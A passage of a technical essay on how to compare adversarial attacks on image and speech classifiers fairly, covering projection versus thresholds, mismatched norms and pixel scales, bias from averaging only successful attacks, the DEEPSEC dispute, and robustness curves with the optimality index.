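### Projection, thresholds and separate budgets

In L2, projection shortens a perturbation without changing its direction. Projecting an attack's perturbations gives a success rate at least as high as applying a common threshold, because both procedures count every success within ε, and some larger perturbations may still succeed after projection. A perfect minimum-norm attack already finds the smallest perturbation that succeeds, so any perturbation larger than ε fails after projection, and both procedures give 80% in the example.

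Thresholding and projection give different results when an attack overshoots. With κ = 1 in the linear example, the perturbation sizes are 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 3.5. A threshold of 1.0 leaves two successes, or 40%. Projection to 1.0 leaves four, because the attacks at 1.1 and 1.3 need only 0.6 and 0.8 to succeed. An evaluator who applies a threshold to a Carlini-Wagner attack should therefore set κ = 0 and let the search converge. Otherwise, the score will partly reflect how far the attack overshoots.

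In other norms, projection also changes the perturbation's direction. Projecting onto an L∞ ball clips every coordinate to the range [−ε, ε], and projecting onto an L1 ball moves every coordinate towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. An attack that enforces the limit throughout its search can compensate for a smaller change in one coordinate by changing others, which is not possible when the perturbation is projected only after the search has ended.

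Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measured how much this matters. They gave L1 attacks a budget of 4 on CIFAR-10 images and then also capped the change to any one colour value at 16/255. On 4,750 images, they compared attacks that respected the cap throughout the search with attacks that ignored it and had their largest changes clipped at the end:

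| Attack | Clipped at the end | Cap respected throughout |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1 (fixed budget) | 46.72% | 92.21% |
| FMN-L1 (minimum norm) | 3.83% | 91.94% |

Within the same final limits, clipping lowered one attack's score by 45 points and the other's by 88. The minimum-norm attack probably lost more because its perturbations end just past the decision boundary, so removing almost any part of them undoes the error. APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, continues past the boundary, so its perturbations can be clipped somewhat and still cause an error. The experiment clips to a coordinate cap rather than a plain ε-ball, but the mechanism is the same. A low score for a projected Carlini-Wagner attack is therefore weak evidence that no adversarial example exists within ε.

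Shirian and colleagues also set a separate budget for each image, to test whether the capped perturbations were more spread out only because they were smaller in total. For every image on which the capped attack had succeeded, they reran the uncapped attack with the L1 size of the capped perturbation as its budget, to a tolerance of 0.25%. For APGD, the rerun succeeded on 99.29% of these images from CIFAR-10 and 96.95% of those from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

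A perfect uncapped attack would have scored 100%, since the capped perturbation was within its budget. The missing 0.71% and 3.05% are therefore failures of the search, which a matched mean cannot reveal. Image-by-image budgets also correct the comparison in the five-image example, because the bounded attack receives a budget of 3.0 for the image that needs it.

However, image-by-image budgets can't reveal whether the bounded attack would have succeeded with smaller perturbations. The unbounded attack with the doubled sizes would set budgets of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 6.0, and both attacks would score 100%. The bounded attack can at best tie, even if it could have succeeded with half the size. The procedure also leaves out images on which the first attack failed, and its score applies to only one pair of attacks, so the evaluator has to run everything again to add a third.

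A common threshold avoids both problems. Its weakness is that someone has to choose ε, and the order of two attacks may differ at another ε. (Plotting the scores for all values of ε removes that choice.)

### Published comparisons and the case for the mean

In an early example of mean matching, Liu and colleagues attacked 100 ImageNet images with an optimisation attack and with a fast gradient attack, which takes a single step of length B along the gradient. Their optimisation attack has a distance term, but they set its weight to zero because the optimiser started at the original image and found adversarial examples near it without the term. The learning rate then controlled the size of the perturbation. The average root-mean-square change was under 2 grey levels out of 255 with a low rate, and about 23 with a rate of 4 and 100 iterations. They then chose B so that the fast gradient images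 had almost the same average.

The two attacks' mean perturbation sizes matched to within about 5%. Across the five networks, the mean was between 22.5 and 23.8 for the optimisation attack and between 23.5 and 23.7 for the fast gradient attack. The network under attack correctly classified none of the images perturbed by the optimisation attack and 1% to 5% of those perturbed by the fast gradient attack.

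This gap probably shows that one step along the gradient is a weaker search than 100 steps. In the five-image example, the spread of the sizes alone could produce such a gap, but that is unlikely here. Changes of less than 2 grey levels were already enough to fool the attacked network, so at 23 both attacks were well beyond most images' minimal distances, as if ε in the example were 30 instead of 1. The mean was therefore good enough for this comparison. Liu and colleagues needed such large perturbations to fool other networks as well, where the question of size is more complicated.

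*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) avoids matching by using one score per norm. It compares all L∞ attacks by their success rate within a given budget and all L0, L1 and L2 attacks by their median perturbation size. The L∞ score therefore applies the same size limit to minimum-norm attacks as to PGD.

Mean matching takes one run of each attack and one average. Comparing the attacks at a common threshold takes the same two runs, as long as the evaluator has kept the individual perturbation sizes. Mean matching does save work when the only figure available is a mean from another paper and rerunning that attack is impractical. A reader can then still measure PGD's success rate at that size, provided they don't expect it to reach 100%.

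The mean is also the right quantity for questions about average distortion. If an attacker alters a large batch of images and has to keep the total change small, being able to change hard images more is an advantage. In that setting, 100% against 80% correctly describes what the two attacks achieve. It is misleading as evidence about attacks that must stay within a limit on each image, and most claims about defences assume such a limit.

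Other studies match sizes to compare the perturbations themselves. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) measures interactions between the parts of a perturbation, and calls it unfair to compare these between perturbations of different magnitude. If the multi-step attack takes m steps with step size α, the paper gives the single-step attack a step size of αm. This makes the magnitudes similar as long as the gradient keeps roughly the same length, which according to the paper should hold for losses built on logits. The match is only approximate, because steps that change direction end closer to the start than one long step does. This is probably acceptable for a study of perturbation structure, since success rate is not the outcome being measured.

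### Why sizes in different norms do not match

All six procedures assume that both attacks measure size in the same norm. PGD usually works in L∞ and the best-known Carlini-Wagner attack in L2, so evaluators are tempted to convert one into the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) lists the budgets that researchers commonly use for such images, which the table sets beside the size of a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255:

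| Norm | Change of 8/255 to every value | Common budget |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 3,072 | 360 |
| L1 | 96.4 | 24 |
| L2 | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| L∞ | 8/255 | 8/255 |

A perturbation that just fits the L∞ budget can therefore be three and a half times the L2 budget. Conversely, changing a single colour value by 0.5 fits the L2 budget exactly but is about sixteen times the L∞ budget. Neither budget is stricter, because each allows perturbations that the other forbids.

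The factor √N, where N is the number of values, gives the L2 size of the largest perturbation in the L∞ ball. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) instead looks for an L2 ball of about the same volume as the L∞ ball and uses the approximation

ε₂ = √(N/π) · ε∞

For 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this gives 0.98 instead of 1.74. Such conversions are easy to get wrong, as the paper's own figures show. For MNIST, it converts 0.1 to 1.58, which is correct for 784 values. For CIFAR, it converts 2/255 to 36/255, which is the result if N is the 1,024 pixels of an image rather than its 3,072 colour values. With N = 3,072, the result would be about 63/255.

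Equal volume does not mean equal difficulty either, because an attack looks for the worst point in the ball and not a typical one. In the linear example, the most that a perturbation can reduce the logit gap is ε∞‖w‖₁ under an L∞ budget and ε₂‖w‖₂ under an L2 budget. The two budgets are equally dangerous when

ε₂ = ε∞ · ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂

The ratio of the norms is √N if the gradient is spread evenly over all values and 1 if it is concentrated on a single value. For an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the equivalent L2 budget can therefore be anywhere from 0.03 to 1.74, depending on the model and the image. Even for a linear classifier, no fixed factor converts one budget into the other.

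Perturbations that match in one norm can differ greatly in another. In the matched ImageNet runs of Shirian and colleagues, the capped and uncapped perturbations had practically the same L1 size, but their median L∞ size (the largest single change) was 0.0157 with the cap and 0.4569 without it, about 29 times as large.

Attacks that appear to share a threshold may be limited in different norms. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) limits PGD to an L∞ size of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and to 0.3 on MNIST. For the Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks, it sets a maximum L2 size of 4, apparently for all the datasets. On CIFAR-10, that is 2.3 times the largest L2 size PGD could reach and more than five times the mean L2 size, 0.74 or less, that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed against the adversarially trained models in the FAB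 paper. A threshold that high would reject almost nothing, so the attack is practically unbounded.

On MNIST the imbalance is reversed, because an L∞ budget of 0.3 allows L2 sizes up to 8.4. The limits may be reasonable for testing a defence against each attack separately, but they do not justify ranking the attacks.

Results in two norms can still broadly agree. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) attacked neural networks that model brain responses and found a correlation of 0.97 between the L2 and L∞ results, although the order of the models by sensitivity changed slightly. Such agreement supports a general conclusion but does not settle the order of models with similar sensitivity.

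Sometimes the attacks have no common norm. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) compares attacks on speech recognition, some of which add noise to the recording, while others put a sound in front of it or resynthesise it from altered features. The paper calls exact norm matching "not meaningful" here. It tries a range of strengths for each attack, discards every setting that scores below 2.5 on any of three automatic measures of speech quality, and from the rest keeps the one that causes the most recognition errors on a substitute model. The threshold applies to settings, not to single recordings. If the quality scores are averages over the validation recordings, as seems likely, a setting can pass even when some of its recordings score far below 2.5, as in the five-image problem.

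### Pixel scales, root-mean-square distance and rounding

Even within one norm, two sizes are comparable only if they use the same pixel scale. A change of 8 grey levels is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 0.063 on a scale from −1 to 1. L1 and L2 sizes change by the same factors, while L0 stays the same because it only counts how many values changed.

Many classifiers also standardise their inputs by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a change of 0.031 becomes 0.125. If the three colour channels have different standard deviations, a single L∞ limit becomes a different limit for each channel, and an L2 ball becomes an ellipsoid that no single ε describes. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) therefore defines its budgets on raw pixels from 0 to 1 and converts them when the model expects standardised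 inputs. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* makes standardisation part of the model, which is less error-prone because the attack works on ordinary pixel values and no conversion is needed.

Liu and colleagues used root-mean-square distance, which is the L2 size divided by √N, here with pixel values from 0 to 255. It describes the typical change to one value, so it can be used to compare images of different dimensions. Dong and colleagues set their L2 limit to 16√N, equivalent to a root-mean-square limit of 16 grey levels.

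On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √N is 388, so the 23 grey levels of Liu and colleagues correspond to an L2 size of about 35 on the scale from 0 to 1. The L2 budget for ImageNet in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* is 128/255, or about 0.5, which is roughly 1/70 of that size.

The average also depends on whether the root is taken before or after averaging over images. In the five-image example, the mean of the five sizes is 1.0, but averaging the squared sizes and then taking the root gives 1.43, because squaring gives the hard image more weight. A paper could report either figure, divided by √N, as the average root-mean-square distance, so it should state which one it uses.

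The nominal budget may also differ from the size of the change that reaches the classifier. If a pixel is already black, an attack cannot darken it, and clipping removes that part of the perturbation. An L∞ attack that changes every value in an image by ε keeps its L∞ size if clipping removes half of those changes, but its L2 size falls to 71% of the original. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) usefully reports the mean L1, L2 and L∞ sizes for 1,000 images after clipping to the valid range, next to the nominal ε. To match means, an evaluator needs these measured sizes for the bounded attack as well.

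Rounding to whole grey levels matters most for small L2 perturbations. The ImageNet budget of 128/255, for instance, equals a root-mean-square change of a third of a grey level. If an attack spread that budget evenly, saving the image as an ordinary file would remove the perturbation. Real perturbations are uneven, so some of the larger changes survive.

Rounding can also make a perturbation larger. If every value changes by 0.6 of a grey level, rounding turns each change into a whole level and increases the L2 size by two thirds, possibly beyond the budget. If the original image has whole values, rounding cannot push a perturbation past an L∞ budget of 8/255, because a change of at most 8 levels still rounds to at most 8 levels. Comparing a rounded L2 attack with an unrounded one can therefore favour either attack. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial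 Attacks* (2021) keeps all its adversarial images at whole pixel values and reports their perturbation sizes on the scale from 0 to 1. To match sizes on images that can be stored, an evaluator has to clip and round each image before classifying it and measuring the perturbation.

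## What goes wrong when only successful attacks are averaged?

When an attack fails on an image, there is no perturbation size to record, so many papers average only over the successes. Attacks tend to fail on the images that need the largest perturbations. Each failure therefore usually removes a large value from the average, and a weak attack can have a smaller mean perturbation than a strong one.

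### How failures lower the mean

The five images from the earlier example have minimal distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 3.0, so a perfect attack succeeds on all of them with a mean perturbation size of 1.0. Suppose another attack makes every perturbation 50% larger than necessary and fails on the two hardest images. Its successful perturbations have sizes of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.6. This attack does worse on every image, yet its mean is 40% smaller. An evaluator who set PGD's budget to that mean would also give PGD 0.6 instead of 1.0.

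The mean over the successes differs from the mean minimal distance of all the inputs by the sum of two terms:

- overshoot: the average amount by which the successful perturbations exceed the minimal distances of their inputs
- selection: the mean minimal distance of the inputs on which the attack succeeded, minus the mean minimal distance of all inputs

In the example, the overshoot is 0.2 and the selection term is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6. Only the overshoot measures how good the attack's perturbations are. The selection term would be close to zero if the attack failed on random inputs, but it is negative whenever the inputs it fails on are harder than average.

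### Two loss functions on MNIST

The comparison of seven losses by Carlini and Wagner contains a clear case. They ran the L2 attack on 1,000 images with 20 search steps for c and 10,000 iterations for each step. The loss they call f₆ is the logit gap, cut off at zero. Their f₂ has the same form but uses the probabilities F in place of the logits Z:

f₂(x′) = max( max{F(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − F(x′)ₜ , 0 )

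For the easiest and hardest labels, they attacked towards every wrong label and kept the least or most difficult one. The table gives the mean L2 size over the successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets:

| Loss | Easiest label | Random label | Hardest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₂ (probabilities) | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f₆ (logits) | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |

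With f₆, the mean perturbation grows as the target label gets harder, as it should. With f₂, it shrinks because fewer images remain in the mean. It could not shrink on a fixed set of images, because reaching the hardest label on each image takes at least as large a perturbation as reaching the easiest. On the 18% of images where f₂ reached even the hardest label, the easiest label must have taken a perturbation of 2.93 or less on average, compared with 4.55 over all the images where f₂ reached any wrong label.

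Ranking the seven losses by their means alone would put f₂ first for random labels. For the hardest label, it would put the three losses that succeeded on 17% to 24% of images in the top three places. Carlini and Wagner avoid this mistake. They print the success rate beside every mean, state that the means cover only successful attacks, and choose f₆.

Sometimes the success rate and the mean size together are enough to settle the comparison. Sizes cannot be negative, so the mean over a share p of the images is at most the overall mean divided by p. For the easiest label, the f₆ mean on the images where f₂ succeeded is therefore at most 1.94/0.80, or 2.43. The f₂ mean on the same images was 4.55, nearly twice as large. For random labels the limit is 3.47/0.44, or 7.9, so f₂, with a mean of 3.22, could be either better or worse than f₆ on the images where f₂ succeeded.

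The method for keeping pixels in the valid range changes the f₂ results even more. With random labels, f₂ had a mean of 3.22 at 44% success with the tanh variable, 8.99 at 63% with clipping inside the loss, and 15.06 at 74% with clipping after each step. Ranking the three methods by mean reverses their ranking by success rate. The additional images solved by clipping after each step can't fully explain its higher mean. If the 74% includes the 44%, clipping after each step must also have produced larger perturbations on images that the tanh version solved. If the mean for those images had stayed at 3.22, the additional images would need a mean of about 32, but no perturbation of 784 pixels can be larger than 28.

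In tests by Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, fixing c at 1 barely changed the mean perturbation size for the hardest label, although the attack then failed on two images in three. Selection probably explains this too, since the mean included only the successful attacks.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* likewise averages each attack's results over only the correctly classified images on which that attack succeeded, so its means for FAB, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool may cover different images. DeepFool had by far the largest mean on the MNIST model discussed above. If it failed on hard images there, its disadvantage is larger than the table shows.

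### The DEEPSEC dispute

*DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019) presented a platform that runs many published attacks and defences through one interface and scores them. The platform measures an attack's distortion by averaging over only the successful adversarial examples, so it has the weakness just described. It also generated adversarial examples on undefended networks, kept those that fooled these networks, and measured how many of them the defended networks classified correctly. The dispute about this selection concerned success rates, not distortion.

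Nicholas Carlini's *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (2019) compares two of the attacks, LLC and ILLC. Both aim for the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability, but LLC takes a single step while ILLC takes many and is much stronger. Against a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, LLC seemed to succeed 39% of the time and ILLC only 16.3%. But the percentages cover only images on which the attack had already fooled the undefended network, which were 134 of 1,000 for LLC and all 1,000 for ILLC. They therefore stand for about 52 images and 163 images. The table doesn't show how LLC would have done on the other 866.

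In a GitHub thread, *Comparing attack effectiveness is done incorrectly* (2019), Carlini pointed out that LLC looked stronger than ILLC against every model but one. He noted that the defended models' average accuracy was 39.4% under LLC and 58.7% under ILLC.

DEEPSEC replied in the thread that a different table compares the attacks on the same model and images, and that LLC is obviously not the stronger attack there. It said the disputed table shows how well defences withstand examples that have already fooled the undefended model, so subtracting its accuracies from 100% does not give an attack's success rate. Carlini agreed with this reading but expected people to cite the table as evidence that LLC is stronger against defended models, because no other table covered both attacks on such models.

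The reply is correct about what the numbers mean. They can be used to compare several defences against one attack, because each defence is tested on the same examples, but they can't be used to compare attacks. An average over attacks is also hard to interpret, because the 134 LLC examples together count as much as the 1,000 from ILLC.

A larger budget can cause the same problem. Carlini noted that in one DEEPSEC table, an attack on MNIST succeeded less often with an L∞ budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, which should never happen. If the platform again kept only the examples that fooled the undefended network, the larger budget would have added harder images to the set, which could have lowered the success rate.

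Carlini objected more broadly that replaying stored examples measures only whether attacks transfer between models. In *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), the owner of the DEEPSEC repository answered that the paper explicitly assumes an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini replied that the abstract and conclusions should then state this assumption too. He also presented the critique as a poster at the conference where DEEPSEC appeared. The project's README mentions restructured code but no correction of the results.

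### Counting failures as infinite

The simplest remedy is to keep every image and count each failure as a perturbation of infinite size. A single failure then makes the mean infinite, but the median stays finite as long as the attack succeeds on more than half the images. In the five-image example, the wasteful attack has sizes of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, ∞ and ∞. Its median is 0.9 and the perfect attack's is 0.6, so the perfect attack now correctly ranks as the better one.

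Taking the median of the successes alone still understates the median perturbation size for all images. If an attack fails on a share q of the images, and these are the ones that need the largest perturbations, the median of its successes is the (1 − q)/2 quantile of the full distribution. For f₂ with random labels, where 44% of attacks succeed, that is the 22nd percentile.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) scores each attack by its median squared L2 distance over all samples, divided by the number of input values. Its table lists "fails" instead of a number where a one-step gradient attack did not work on distilled networks. *A principled approach for generating adversarial images under non-smooth dissimilarity metrics* (2019) marks the median with an asterisk if an attack succeeded on more than half the images but not all.

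*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) reports both the success rate and the median perturbation size. On one of the paper's four MNIST models, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on only 3% of images, so it has no median there. The summary table leaves the attack's median blank and gives its success rate as 40%. That rate is a geometric mean over the four models, so the one very low value pulls it down sharply. If the attack succeeded on every image for the other three models, the ordinary average would be about 76%. Running ten times as many iterations raised the reported rate only from 40.19% to 40.20%, so the failures did not come from stopping too early.

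Rony, Granger and colleagues also compare their own attack, ALMA, with the minimum-norm attack FMN. ALMA adjusts the penalty weight during a single run. On ImageNet with 1,000 iterations in L1, averaged geometrically over three models, FMN had a median perturbation of 7.58 and a success rate of 93.93%, while ALMA had 12.10 and 100%. They describe FMN's lower success rate as the trade-off for its lower median. But the failures can hardly have produced the lower median. Counting them as infinite perturbations can only raise it, and dropping those 6% of images would at most move it from the 50th percentile of all images to the 47th. FMN therefore probably found smaller perturbations for typical images, and ALMA was more reliable on the hard ones.

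The median can also mislead, because it ignores how an attack does on the harder half of the images. An attack that solves the three easiest of the five images perfectly and fails on the other two has a median of 0.6, the same as the perfect attack. Their success rates are 60% and 100%, so papers should report the success rate with every median as well as every mean.

Counting each failure as a large finite perturbation would keep the mean usable, but the result depends on the size chosen. For f₂ with random labels, counting each failure as 9 gives a mean of 6.5, and counting it as 28, the largest possible size on MNIST, gives 17.1. Both are well above the 3.47 for f₆, so the order is the same either way. If the success rate were 95% and the difference between the attacks were small, the choice could change which attack ranks first.

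### Comparing only the images that both attacks solved

Another remedy is to average each attack's perturbation sizes over the images on which both attacks succeeded. For the perfect attack and the wasteful one, these are the three easiest images, and the mean sizes are 0.4 and 0.6. The selection term is the same for both, so the difference of 0.2 is exactly the wasteful attack's average overshoot on those images.

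Comparing attacks only on the images that all of them solve gives the better attack no credit for the images that only it could solve. The comparison also doesn't measure performance on hard images, because it excludes every image on which the weaker attack fails. For f₂ and f₆ with the hardest label, it would leave at most 18% of the test images. Adding more attacks shrinks the common set further, and a single attack that fails on every image leaves it empty.

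Comparing attacks in pairs keeps the sets larger but can produce a circular ranking. Suppose three attacks each fail on one of three images:

| Attack | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | fails |
| B | fails | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | fails | 2 |

A beats B on image 2, B beats C on image 3, and C beats A on image 1. If failures are counted as infinite, all three attacks have a median of 2 and correctly tie. The common set can therefore help explain why two means differ, but it is a poor basis for ranking several attacks.

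When the aim is to measure the model rather than rank attacks, one attack's failures matter less because another may succeed. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to combine attacks image by image instead of comparing their averages. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) do this by keeping the smallest perturbation that any attack in a pool found for each image. They also count every misclassification as a success, even when a run targeted one wrong label and produced another. A stricter rule would have counted some of these as failures, so a success rate is only meaningful if the paper states which labels count.

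### Images that the model already gets wrong

If a model misclassifies an image without any attack, the minimal distance for an untargeted attack on that image is zero. Carlini and Wagner note that when a classifier is 80% accurate, as their CIFAR-10 network was, an attack on the easiest label needs no change for 20% of the images. If their mean distance of 0.17 for the easiest label includes these zeros, as their remark suggests, the mean for the correctly classified images was about 0.21.

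If misclassified images are included as zeros, the mean perturbation size equals the model's accuracy times the mean over the correctly classified images. Including them doesn't change the order of two attacks on the same model, because both means are multiplied by the same accuracy, but it can change the order of two models. Suppose model A is 95% accurate with a mean of 1.0 over the images it classifies correctly, and model B is 80% accurate with a mean of 1.1. B looks more robust without the zeros, but including them puts A ahead, at 0.95 to 0.88. The mean without zeros measures how hard it is to break a correct answer, while the mean with zeros also counts the errors the model makes without an attack.

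Counting misclassified images as successes with zero perturbation also lowers the median perturbation size. At 80% accuracy, the median over all images is the 37.5th percentile of the correctly classified ones. The success rate rises, because an attack that does nothing already scores 20%. Comparing PGD's success rate over all images with a Carlini-Wagner rate over the correctly classified ones therefore favours PGD.

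Some papers, as Carlini and colleagues mention in a footnote, instead call an input adversarial if the model's prediction for it differs from its prediction for the original. Under this definition, a misclassified image has a distance above zero, and an attack on it may count as successful even if it makes the model classify the image correctly. If the attack must produce a chosen target label, a misclassified image contributes zero only if the model already assigns it that label.

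Scionis and colleagues plot the share of all tested images whose perturbation size exceeds ε, so they don't have to choose between keeping and dropping the misclassified images. At ε = 0 this share is the model's ordinary accuracy, because the misclassified images have a perturbation size of zero, which does not exceed ε. An image on which every attack failed counts toward the share at every ε.

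## What does a full curve show that a matched average does not?

A robustness curve plots the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly at each perturbation budget, so there is no need to choose a common threshold. The average perturbation size reduces this curve to one number, and attacks with the same average can have very different curves.

### How each kind of attack produces a curve

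As before, d(x) is the size of the perturbation that an attack found for input x. It is 0 if the model already misclassifies x and ∞ if the attack failed. For n inputs, the curve is

ρ(ε) = (number of inputs with d(x) > ε) / n

The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy, ρ(0), and drops by 1/n at each recorded size. An attack finds only upper bounds on the minimal distances, so its curve lies on or above the true one. A stronger attack gives a lower curve. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) plots the share of errors instead, which is the same curve upside down.

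A minimum-norm attack produces the whole curve in one run. As Carlini and colleagues explain, the evaluator sorts the perturbation sizes and moves a threshold along them. Running a Carlini-Wagner attack once on 1,000 images therefore gives the accuracy at every ε.

A single run of PGD can't be used in this way, because PGD doesn't stop at the decision boundary and most of its perturbations end near the edge of the budget. Thresholding the perturbation sizes from a run at 8/255 would give a curve that stays almost flat up to 8/255 and then drops, whatever the model's minimal distances are.

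Evaluators can instead run PGD separately at many budgets, or search for the smallest budget that works on each image. Cinà and colleagues search, using ten runs per image. For L∞ attacks, they start at 1/255 and double the budget after a failure or halve it after a success. Once they have one budget that fails and one that works, they repeatedly test the midpoint between the largest failing budget and the smallest working one. Suppose PGD needs a budget of 5.3/255 on some image. In units of 1/255, it fails at 1, 2 and 4, succeeds at 8 and 6, fails at 5, succeeds at 5.5, fails at 5.25, and succeeds at 5.375 and 5.3125. The recorded size is 5.3125/255, which is accurate enough to plot.

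Separate runs at many budgets can reveal a flaw that the search cannot. A larger budget allows everything that a smaller one does, so if the success rate falls as ε grows, the attack is probably flawed. A curve made from sorted sizes can't show this, because sorting ensures that the share of unsolved inputs never rises with ε. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the horizontal axis until the attack succeeds on every input. If either kind of curve levels off above zero, the height of the plateau is the share of inputs the attack never solved.

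### The area and the height of the curve

Take a single input. Its own curve is 1 while ε is below d(x) and 0 from there on, so the area under it is d(x). Averaging over all inputs gives

∫₀^∞ ρ(ε) dε = (1/n) Σ d(x)

The area under the robustness curve is the mean perturbation size, with the misclassified inputs counted as zeros. The median size is the budget at which the curve falls to one half.

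The height of the curve gives the success rate. If the misclassified inputs count as successes, ρ(ε) is simply 1 minus the success rate at ε. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, compute the success rate of untargeted attacks only over the inputs that the model classifies correctly at the start. In that case

ρ(ε) = ρ(0) · (1 − success rate at ε)

For example, if a model has an ordinary accuracy of 80% and an attack's success rate is 25%, the model still classifies 60% of the inputs correctly. The usual score for PGD is thus the height of a curve, and the usual score for a Carlini-Wagner attack is the area under the same kind of curve.

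If the attack fails on even one input, the full area is infinite, so evaluators often stop at an upper limit ε_max. The area up to that limit is the mean of min(d(x), ε_max), which counts every failure as a perturbation of size ε_max. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) computes this area for CIFAR-10 up to 16 grey levels, beyond which a person can see the perturbation, and up to 30, beyond which a person would no longer recognise the class. An area score therefore still depends on a choice of ε, but less than a score at a single budget does.

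### Equal means and crossing curves

If two attacks have the same mean perturbation size, the areas under their curves are equal. If one curve is lower over some range of budgets, it must therefore be higher over another. So unless the curves coincide, they cross, and which attack is better depends on the budget ε.

Suppose attacks A and B find these perturbation sizes on the same four images, all of which the model classifies correctly at the start:

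| Attack | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The robustness curves have the following heights:

| Attack | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.15 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| B | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |

At the shared mean of 1.0, both attacks succeed on half the images, so comparing success rates at that size also makes them look equal. At 0.5, A fools the model on two images and B on none. At 1.5, A fools it on three and B on all four. A is the better choice for testing whether a model is safe against very small changes, and B is better for finding the size at which it fails completely.

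A curve still doesn't show which image each perturbation size belongs to. If one attack needs sizes of 1 and 2 on two images and another needs 2 and 1, their curves are identical. But an evaluator who ran both attacks and kept the smaller perturbation for each image would get 1 and 1.

### The optimality index

Cinà and colleagues judge each attack against this image-by-image minimum, taken over a whole pool of attacks. Scionis and colleagues call the resulting curve the attack frontier. Let ε₀ be the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and measure all areas from 0 to ε₀. The optimality index of attack a is

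index(a) = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area of a) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area of the frontier)

ρ(0) · ε₀ is the area for an attack that finds nothing within ε₀. The index is the area the attack removes from this rectangle, as a share of what the whole pool removes. It is 1 for an attack that matches the frontier and 0 for one that finds nothing within ε₀. Cinà and colleagues print ρ(ε₀) in place of ρ(0), but their explanation makes clear they mean the ordinary accuracy. They average the index to compare attacks across models.

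In the example, the best sizes are 0.2, 0.4, 1.1 and 1.4, so the frontier has an area of 0.775 and ε₀ is 1.4. The area up to 1.4 is 0.8 for A and 1.0 for B. The indices are

- A: (1.4 − 0.8) / (1.4 − 0.775) = 0.96
- B: (1.4 − 1.0) / (1.4 − 0.775) = 0.64

A and B have the same mean, but A scores far higher because the index counts its perturbation of 2.2 as only 1.4. A would still have scored 0.96 if it had failed on the fourth image. The index penalizes attacks too little for failing on the hardest inputs, so readers also need the success rate.

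The index also depends heavily on the hardest input, which sets ε₀. With a fifth image on which both attacks find a perturbation of size 10, ε₀ rises to 10, the area of the frontier is 2.62, and A and B each have an area of 2.8. Both indices become 7.2/7.38, or about 0.976, so an image on which the two attacks did equally well has raised B's index from 0.64.

For this reason, if the model starts at 100% accuracy and the hardest input needs four times the average distance, an index of 98% means that the perturbations are 6% too large on average, not 2%. This average counts sizes above ε₀ as ε₀.

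A more basic limitation is that the frontier may be far from the true minimal distances. If every image has an adversarial perturbation of size 1 but every attack in the pool finds only one of size 2, every attack gets an index of 1, just as if they had all found the minimal perturbations.

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) compared the best results of seven attacks with the exact minimal distances, using MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks small enough for an exact method. These best results overestimated the distances by between 2.04% and 4.65% on average and predicted the exact distances almost perfectly (average R² above 0.99).

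This is good evidence that a varied pool can come close, but only for small networks. Marro and Lombardi also prove that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given budget is NP-complete for networks built from sums, multiplications by constants and the function max(x, 0). No known algorithm solves every such problem in a time that stays manageable as the network grows, so an evaluator usually can't check the frontier for a large defended model. The frontier may be much too high if the defence hides useful gradients and every attack in the pool relies on them.

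### Minimum-norm ensembles against AutoAttack

The most thorough use of these curves so far is the July 2026 study by Scionis and colleagues. It compares ensembles of minimum-norm attacks with AutoAttack, the standard tool for measuring robustness at a fixed budget. AutoAttack runs two versions of APGD with different losses, then FAB, then Square, which needs no gradients. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, uses AutoAttack for its rankings.

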